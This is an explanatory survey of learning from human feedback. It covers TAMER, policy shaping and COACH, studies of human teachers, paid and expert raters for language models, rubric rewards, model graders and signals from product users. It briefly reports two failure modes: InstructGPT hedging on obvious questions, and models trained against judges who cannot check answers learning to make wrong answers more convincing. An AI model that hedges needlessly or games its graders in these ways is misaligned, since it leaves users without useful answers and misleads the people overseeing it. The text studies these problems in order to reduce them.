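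TAMER depends on the same action getting roughly the same score throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues built a case where this fails. They wanted a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of rewards, which the program summed into a large score, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, but a single reward was a much lower score than the earlier burst, and the robot started moving.

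For example, suppose the program expects a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A reward of 1 for staying is meant as praise, but because it is much lower than 5, the program lowers its prediction for staying. Once that prediction drops below 3, the robot prefers to move. An ordinary teacher could easily cause this by praising a new skill warmly and then giving only a brief "good" when the robot repeats it.

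### Policy shaping: feedback as a label, right or wrong

In policy shaping, the strength of the praise does not matter. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each piece of feedback as a label saying that the action was right or wrong, and assume that a label is correct with probability C. The program counts the labels for each action in each state. If d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

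Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before any labels arrive, the odds that the action is right are even. A "right" label has probability C if the action is right and 1 − C if it is wrong. Each "right" label therefore multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Opposite labels cancel, so the final odds depend only on the difference d between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels.

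| Chance that a label is correct (C) | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | Lead needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.997 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.967 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.646 | 0.691 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Never |

An unreliable teacher needs to give more labels than the last column shows, because some of them cancel each other out. For one right action in one state, a teacher with C = 0.7 needs 10 labels on average to give four more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and a teacher with C = 0.55 needs 150 to give 15 more.

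The agent also learns from the ordinary reward of the task, and the program multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. Suppose the agent's own experience gives a 60% chance to going left and 40% to going right. A teacher with C = 0.7 has labelled going right as correct once and has not labelled going left, which therefore counts as 0.5. The products are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for right and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left, so the agent still slightly favours left. If the "correct" labels for going right outnumber the "incorrect" ones by four, the product for right rises to 0.4 × 0.967 = 0.387, and the agent now favours right.

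Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with simulated teachers on small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the gain over an agent that learned alone, as a share of the highest possible reward. When the teacher correctly labeled every action, policy shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while treating the labels as reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. Policy shaping was not the best method in every comparison, but it never did clearly worse than the agent that learned alone.

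These simulated teachers made only random errors. People also make systematic errors, which more labels would only reinforce. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested the method with people.

The researchers asked 26 volunteers from their campus to play Pac-Man for five minutes and then label the moves in recorded games. A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy labelled the same moves. The researchers set C, the assumed reliability of the labels, at 0.7 for everyone, trained agents with each set of labels, and averaged the agents' scores over 1,000 games of learning. When several people teach the same agent, a program can instead try to estimate each person's reliability.

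| Source of the labels | Average score on board 2 | Average score on board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher, which the researchers had expected to do best, did worse than the volunteers because it labelled every departure from its own strategy as wrong, even when the move was part of another way to win. The volunteers accepted any sensible move. All the agents would have learned these boards eventually, so the labels affected only how fast they learned.

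The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves, so what people think silence means also matters. Those who were told that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval gave less useful labels. The same instructions told them to press "correct" only when they were sure Pac-Man had made the best move, so many good moves may not have been marked "correct".

### COACH: feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

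TAMER and policy shaping are both based on the assumption that an action deserves the same feedback at every stage of training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares.

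The dog's moves followed a script. On its first two walks, it went straight across the green (bad), around it by a long route (acceptable) or around it by the shortest route (good), depending on the group. On the third walk every dog took the long route, so all the participants judged the same first step, on a scale from −50 for severe punishment to 50 for generous praise.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median |
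|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on what the dog had done before, and to punish it otherwise. Under policy shaping, these labels would cancel out. If a teacher praised the long route five times while the dog was learning to avoid the green, they would have to criticise it six times before the program treated it as wrong.

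MacGlashan and colleagues describe this pattern with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is again the total reward expected after taking action a, and V(s) is the total expected from the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the long route 6 and the shortest route 10. If a dog always crosses the green, the long route has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6 and deserves praise, but if the dog already takes the shortest route, the long route's advantage is 6 − 10 = −4. Once the dog reliably takes the shortest route, the advantage of doing so is 10 − 10 = 0, which explains why praise fades.

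People's scores did not fully match the prediction. A dog that had always taken the long route should have received a neutral score for taking it again, but people punished it the most. They had been told to make the dog walk as fast as possible, so they may have been trying to break a mediocre habit.

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, treats each score as an estimate of the advantage. If θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, f for the person's score and π(s, a) for the probability of the action just taken, the program changes θ by

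Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps frequent actions from dominating because they receive more scores. If people's scores follow the advantage function, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

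On the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills. The trainer had helped design COACH and deliberately used the teaching strategies it supports, so this comparison is weak evidence about what an untrained owner could do.

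The controls also required some inside knowledge. The trainer had buttons for −1, 1 and 4. The first two mainly affected the last second or so of behaviour, while the 4 also affected much earlier behaviour. To teach the robot to approach a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed 4 to reinforce the whole approach. With the settings used, behaviour had to be almost four minutes old before the effect of that button on it fell by half, and the entire lesson was shorter than that. A newcomer who pressed 4 to mean "very good" would have reinforced everything the robot had done since the start.

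### Delay, tiredness and fading praise

People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so by the time its trainer pressed a button, it had made between 6 and 24 more. TAMER divides each score among the recent decisions, about 18 in this case. COACH assigned the score to the decision made six steps earlier and let its effect fade over the ones before that. Both methods spread the feedback over several decisions, so a good decision can be marked down because of a bad one next to it. In the Pac-Man study, the researchers avoided most of the problem by making Pac-Man stand still after each move, which a robot that has to keep its balance can't do.

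Several studies have found that people give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they are tired or because they see no need to praise a skill the agent has mastered. Counting button presses cannot distinguish these explanations, but checking whether teachers still correct the agent's mistakes might, because only a tired teacher would let them pass. Feedback does not always decline. Sophie's teachers gave more over time, although they were playing a short game for money.

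Fading praise affects the methods differently:

| Method | What "good" means | Effect of weaker or rarer praise for a learned skill |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback as reward | The agent has earned points | The skill seems to be worth less |
| TAMER | The person would give this action a high score | Weaker praise lowers the prediction, and the agent may drop the skill |
| Policy shaping | This action is right | Earlier labels still count |
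| COACH | This is better than what the agent usually does | The skill stays, and any further praise strengthens it |

In experiments with simulated teachers, rare feedback could still help if it was usually right. Griffith and colleagues found that policy shaping gained more from perfect labels on one action in ten than from 55% accurate labels on every action. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that guidance on just one step in a hundred could greatly improve learning if it was right 80% of the time. Random errors in labels average out only if the agent keeps returning to the same states, as it can in a game on a 5 × 5 grid. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so it also has to apply feedback to similar situations. The versions of TAMER and COACH on the wheeled robot did this by working from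 features of the image.

### Judging an action or naming a better one

Judgements carry little information. When seven actions are open to Sophie, "wrong" rules out one and leaves six, while "pick up the bowl" leaves only one. But the teacher has to know the right action to give such advice, and the agent has to be able to carry it out. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite evidence that guiding an agent's exploration is the most natural way for people to teach and needs the fewest examples. They add that an agent told to go to an object needs a model of its surroundings to plan a route.

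A person can also say which way to change an action without knowing exactly what it should be, as when a passenger says "further left" without naming an angle. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) builds on an algorithm of this kind, which is confusingly also called COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans). The program learns to predict the advice in each situation and uses the prediction to set the size of its corrections. It makes larger changes if the person keeps saying "further left" and smaller ones if they alternate between left and right, since the action is then probably close to what they want.

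Human teachers mix these methods. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tennis coach who demonstrates a stroke, watches the student try it, suggests a different angle and sometimes just says "well done". With a two-button interface, teachers have to express all of this through one signal. People in Sophie's Kitchen had this difficulty when they used scores to point at the bowl.

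### Teachers who discover the goal as they go

All of these methods assume the teacher knows what the agent should end up doing. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2021) worked with people who often did not know this. Their 14 participants were sound professionals, including composers, musicians and sound designers. Some could program, while others had little to do with technology. A digital synthesiser has dozens of controls whose combined effect is hard to predict, and a sound designer may not know what sound they want until they hear it.

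In a pilot study, four participants used an agent that adjusted 12 hidden sound controls, one at a time. They used two buttons to say whether the last change had brought the sound closer to something they liked or further from it. They enjoyed listening without having to think about the controls, but soon used the buttons for other purposes. One person pressed the negative button to mean "change the sound". Another pressed buttons at random to see what the agent would do. Three of them gave positive feedback 45% of the time and the fourth only 17%, far less than Sophie's teachers.

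The participants also became frustrated. One complained that the agent went on in the same direction even though he kept saying he didn't like the sound. All four wanted to lead the exploration themselves and asked for ways to go back to an earlier sound, jump to an unfamiliar one or turn the knobs by hand. Scurto and colleagues had given the agent three settings, from always exploring at random to always following past feedback. Three of the four participants could not tell the settings apart, so adjusting the algorithm alone would have done little for them.

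The researchers then built a second system, the Co-Explorer, which used a version of TAMER with a neural network and added the controls participants had asked for. People could judge the agent's current direction or mark a whole region of sounds as interesting or uninteresting. Twelve professionals tried it in a workshop. During the first task, which lasted 25 minutes, they let the agent explore on its own for 13 minutes on average, and each judged its direction between 54 and 1,489 times. Two people disliked the idea of marking a region as uninteresting, and one of them feared it would close off sounds he might want later. Five wanted the agent to move more slowly so they could judge it more precisely.

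No value of C would describe these judgements well, because a label can be sincere when the person gives it and "wrong" ten minutes later, after they have heard something that changes what they are looking for. Participants also wanted different amounts of control depending on how they worked. One said that her job required a good result quickly, and that she could not spend long listening to the agent explore. Another was happy to let the agent direct him, and did so more than in his usual practice.

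## Paid raters and domain experts in the training of language models

The sound designers who taught the Co-Explorer judged sounds by what they wanted themselves. A company that trains a language model for millions of strangers can't collect feedback this way, so it pays raters. A rater reads someone else's question, guesses what that person wanted, and decides which answer serves them best. Raters follow the company's guidelines, so their feedback also reflects the company's idea of a good answer.

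### The 40 contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers typically screen raters by their agreement with one another and with experts. Such a test selects raters who are consistent and who share the researchers'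 judgments.

OpenAI's guidelines called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. The three aims can conflict, and OpenAI changed which ones took priority during the project, so the same careful rater could choose differently between the same two answers at different stages. When raters were producing training data, they had to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, though they could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

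The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group without a screening test and kept their judgements out of the training data. That group agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not make raters more consistent with one another. For a rough idea of what 72.6% means, suppose that every pair of answers has a better one and that each rater finds it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

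p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

which gives p ≈ 0.84. On that assumption, about one judgement in six is a mistake. Some of the disagreement was surely a real difference of opinion, but OpenAI could seldom check which, because to save money it had only one rater judge most comparisons.

Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model was itself a language model, which the researchers had altered to produce a score instead of text. It learned by reducing this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

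loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the choice formula with β set to 1. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 points and the rejected one 1 point, it assigns the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training moves them towards the rater's order. OpenAI then trained the policy to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with.

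Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The reward model had also learned more than the quirks of particular raters. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the raters, the models correctly predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters in the training set. But all the raters had followed the same guidelines from OpenAI, so some of their shared preferences came from the company.

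Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. InstructGPT often hedged when the answer was obvious, and they suspect this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

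### From general raters to specialists

OpenAI generally told its raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Many of the questions people now ask language models need such expertise, so developers have turned to specialists for them.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions contributed. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience as software engineers, and raters of answers in other languages had to be fluent. They could search the internet but not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

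Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if anyone said that neither answer was valid. Otherwise they kept the three ratings closest together, dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. Suppose five programmers give a pair of answers 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, and records a 2. Dropping the −3 improves the data if the programmer who gave it was careless, but it loses the best judgement of the five if that programmer was the only one to notice that the second answer's code deletes the user's files.

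The published ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering for the agreement. Since they report the figure for the filtered data, it doesn't show how well the specialists agreed before filtering.

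The companies that managed the raters may also have influenced the ratings. Scale AI's raters usually expressed a clear preference, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual part, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Even so, reward models trained on these comparisons scored about 10 percentage points above the previous best on two standard tests of how well a model picks the better answer.

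Recruiting experts to train language models has become an industry. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She is one of tens of thousands of experts working with Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers. Chiao asks a model questions based on cases from her career, sometimes phrased as a worried parent would ask them and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. She looks for answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and writes better ones. Mercor's experts grade answers against rubrics that they write after consulting others in their field. According to Gold, the company pays its experts more than $1 million a day in total, and software engineers are most in demand, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law.

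CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that jobs through Mercor pay an average of $105 an hour. Generalists who check answers for errors get $50, and a psychiatry specialist can earn up to $350 for designing clinical scenarios and evaluating the model's responses. Developers also want air traffic controllers, litigators and improv actors. Job postings usually don't name the developer, and workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public knows less about how developers use experts' judgements than about what experts earn.

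### Turning expert criteria into a reward

Unlike a comparison, which records only the answer an expert prefers, a rubric records the expert's reasons, and a program can apply them to new answers without asking the expert again. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points and that a grader marks it as met or not met.

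Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model on scores of this kind. If w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward for an answer is

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to treat severe acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The table applies their rubric, in shortened form, to two invented answers. Answer A correctly calculates 780 units and recommends the full dose. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but shows no calculation.

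| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains what the test results indicate | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
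| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

Answer A, the dangerous one, scores higher than B. A physician comparing the two would be unlikely to choose it, but on this rubric correct arithmetic can make up for a bad dose. The result also depends on how the grader reads the criterion about the calculation steps, because its full wording also mentions the adjusted dose. A grader who insisted on the adjusted dose would lower A's score to 0.38, and B would win.

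Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed sums can be brittle. They got better results by showing the rubric to a model grader, GPT-4o mini, and asking it for one overall score. In training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, the grader scored them, and the policy shifted towards the higher-scoring answers. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on overall scores given without a rubric.

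Language models, not experts, generated most of the rubrics in that work. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, which already had human-written rubrics, and tested on another 1,000.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
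| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance matters, but that it can come through either the rubric or the reference answer. If so, an expert could save time by writing one good answer and leaving the criteria to a model. The differences between the last three rows are small, though, and have no margins of error. GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the main tests, so some of the gain from rubrics may have come from learning to produce answers that this grader scores highly.

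Rubrics may also be a poor way to get at what experts know. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions for each task at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers gave 1,539 scores using rubrics written by legal experts, and made 1,530 direct comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, the ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubrics had a correlation of 0.150. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

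Individual comparisons were much less reliable than the overall ranking, matching the intended order about 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores and 50% for guessing. The ranking was more accurate because it combined many judgements, whose random errors partly cancelled out. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in a rubric beforehand. However, the "correct" order in this study came from the prompts that produced the documents, and better rubrics might have recovered it. Model graders showed the same pattern as the lawyers, which suggests that the rubrics were at least part of the problem.

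### What expertise buys

To find out whether experts are worth their price, a researcher has to have experts and non-experts rate the same answers. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist, to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Raters noted, among other things, whether a reply endorsed the poster's account of events, for instance by agreeing that a colleague had acted out of spite. Such agreement can sound supportive but make a quarrel worse.

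Chi and colleagues found that when two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply endorsed the poster's view, a majority of lay raters noticed the endorsement only 60% of the time. Lay raters therefore missed many of the clearer cases. They also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend's replies endorsed the poster's view more. Training a model against judges who cannot check an answer can make its wrong answers more convincing, because the model is rewarded for whatever wins their approval. Chi and colleagues did not test training, but the lay raters' failure to notice endorsement is the kind of blind spot that would allow this.

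A smaller medical study supports the same conclusion. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), 10 laypeople and five physicians rated three chatbots' answers to questions like those patients ask. The laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and similarly. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only suggestive, but a developer who asked only the physicians would have missed this fault, which matters because an accurate answer is of little use to a patient who can't understand it.

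Language models are also replacing crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, as the cheap alternative. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the human coders in 14 earlier papers. Each group labelled the same 20 texts from each paper. In 11 of the 14 papers, the models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd workers did.

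Expert judgement is expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 for each of the 3,069 judgements, although some of the lawyers worked for free. At that price, a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $1.9 million with three judgements per comparison. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour and notes that some labelling tasks take several hours. It makes sense to pay experts to find the errors that only an expert would see, and to let laypeople judge whether an answer is clear.

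### When experts disagree

Paid experts don't always agree on the right answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases.

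Most of the variation in the physicians' marks, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and some physicians being stricter than others accounted for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so screening graders more carefully would barely have helped.

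Borgohain and Mariathas did find one cause of disagreement that a designer could address. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out information, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit a known uncertainty, but make different assumptions about missing details, such as the patient's age. Better questions would therefore reduce disagreement only slightly, since this effect explained about 3% of the variation.

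In some fields, experts disagree because their tastes differ. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive told CNN that the company needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place. Averaging the comedians' scores would not have accounted for this variation, because a joke that works in one country and fails in another has no single correct score.

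In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings and sometimes disagreed for good reasons. The study therefore measures whether crowd workers and models agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. This is fairer than treating the experts' labels as the truth, but a grader can meet this standard and still share the experts' mistakes.

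### Time limits and working conditions

Experts who are rushed may be no more reliable than careful non-experts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work. The union campaigns on these issues, and the sample includes people who rate search results, so the figures may not hold for raters of language models in general.

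Better-paid experts report similar pressure. The news outlet bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who had passed an automated video interview to work for a leading AI developer. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, so tasks disappeared within seconds. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

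These conditions could damage the feedback in at least two ways. A rater who loses pay for running over time has a reason to skip the fact-checking and choose the answer that looks better at a glance, which means a lower β in the choice formula. If a rubric changes halfway through a project, even careful raters will give contradictory judgements, and the reward model has to fit all of them. Neither Communications Workers of America nor bianet measured how many judgements were wrong as a result. A developer could find out cheaply by giving some raters more time with the same answers.

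### How much of the judging has passed to machines

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the rater during training by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on the code. People still have to supply the solutions and the tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that such checks ignore the reasoning behind the result. A model that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel would get full marks. The survey cites work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

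For open questions, developers increasingly use a language model as the grader. In 2023, two public sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human raters. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. With rubrics, the grader only has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

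Model graders did less well in later tests. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, measures agreement with a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample of the English questions, its candidate graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, who scored 0.73 against one another. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a model judged whether answers to exam questions were correct, and the model agreed with the experts fairly well (a kappa of 0.65). Where they disagreed, the experts had tended to look for clinical errors, while model judges relied more on similarity to the reference answer's wording.

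The kind of error a grader makes matters more than the number of errors. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a grader adjusted to match physicians, for all 11 models tested. A grader that is equally strict with all answers does little harm in training, because the policy learns from the differences between answers. Overlooking one kind of error is more dangerous, because training then doesn't discourage that error. The rubric can also miss errors. If no criterion mentions a drug interaction, an answer that gets it wrong loses no points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests for this by having one model insert errors into another's medical answers and grading both versions. If the grader marks every criterion the same way for both versions, they tie.

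Good model graders still depend on human expertise. In the study of emotional support, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed well with the clinical raters, while lay raters did not. But the models applied definitions that the researchers had developed with a clinical psychologist, and the researchers needed clinically trained people to show that the models could be trusted. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written criteria about likely pitfalls did not improve the score. They suspect that anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

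Judging by the market, machines don't seem to be making experts unnecessary. According to bianet, Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Revenue doesn't show how much of the work is writing rubrics, supplying model answers or judging outputs, and non-disclosure agreements make that hard to find out.

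## Feedback collected from the users of a product

Paid raters judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. Once a product is in use, its developer can also record how users react to the answers to their own questions, and train on those reactions. Users follow no guidelines, are not paid for their feedback and are usually thinking about something else.

### Cobot and its regulars

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe an agent that learned this way in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where users typed commands to talk, move between rooms and act out gestures. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to 20 people. At first it spoke only when addressed, but in May 2000 the researchers let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic from the sports pages, introducing two people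 or staying silent. It could also start a "roll call", a local word game in which one person announces a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who shares it joins in.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some gestures that people already used, such as a hug or a spank, but gave them less weight. It credited each reaction mainly to its latest unprompted action. Because it still answered people's questions, a user who rewarded a good answer could end up rewarding whatever Cobot had last done on its own.

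Over five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received feedback 3,171 times, so roughly 95% of its actions drew no response. The feedback came from 254 users, and 218 of them gave it 20 times or fewer. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few people to dominate, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room.

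Cobot learned the preferences of the users who gave it the most feedback. User M loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. User S liked comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Some preferences depended on circumstances, such as those of one user who disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several. For most people, though, the learned policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback or had shown no consistent preference.

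The average reward fell as training went on, which would normally mean that the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. Novelty mattered a lot in LambdaMOO, so people got bored with actions they had once enjoyed. Satisfied users also stopped responding because they saw no need to keep praising Cobot or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even as Cobot's behaviour around them came to match their tastes. As with other teachers whose feedback faded, the counts alone can't show why. The researchers therefore stopped using average reward as a measure and checked whether Cobot's actions matched each person's past rewards.

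### What a product records

Today's products record more kinds of reaction. Users give *explicit* signals to judge the answer. *Implicit* signals are actions users took for another reason, from which a program infers a judgement.

| Signal | What the product records | How it can become a reward | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer | A reward model learns to predict the verdict | The reason, and whether the advice worked |
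| Emoji reaction | A heart or similar symbol on a message | A reward model learns to predict which messages get one | What silence means |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Whether the person kept the proposed text or code | Points for acceptance, a penalty for rejection | Faults that the person finds later |
| Edits | The difference between the draft and the final version | The more the person changes, the lower the score | How much each change matters |
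| Follow-up message | What the person types next | A program looks for complaints or uses them to write a better answer | People who leave without replying |

Emoji reactions fall between the two kinds. A heart expresses approval, but people may add one to be friendly rather than to rate anything.

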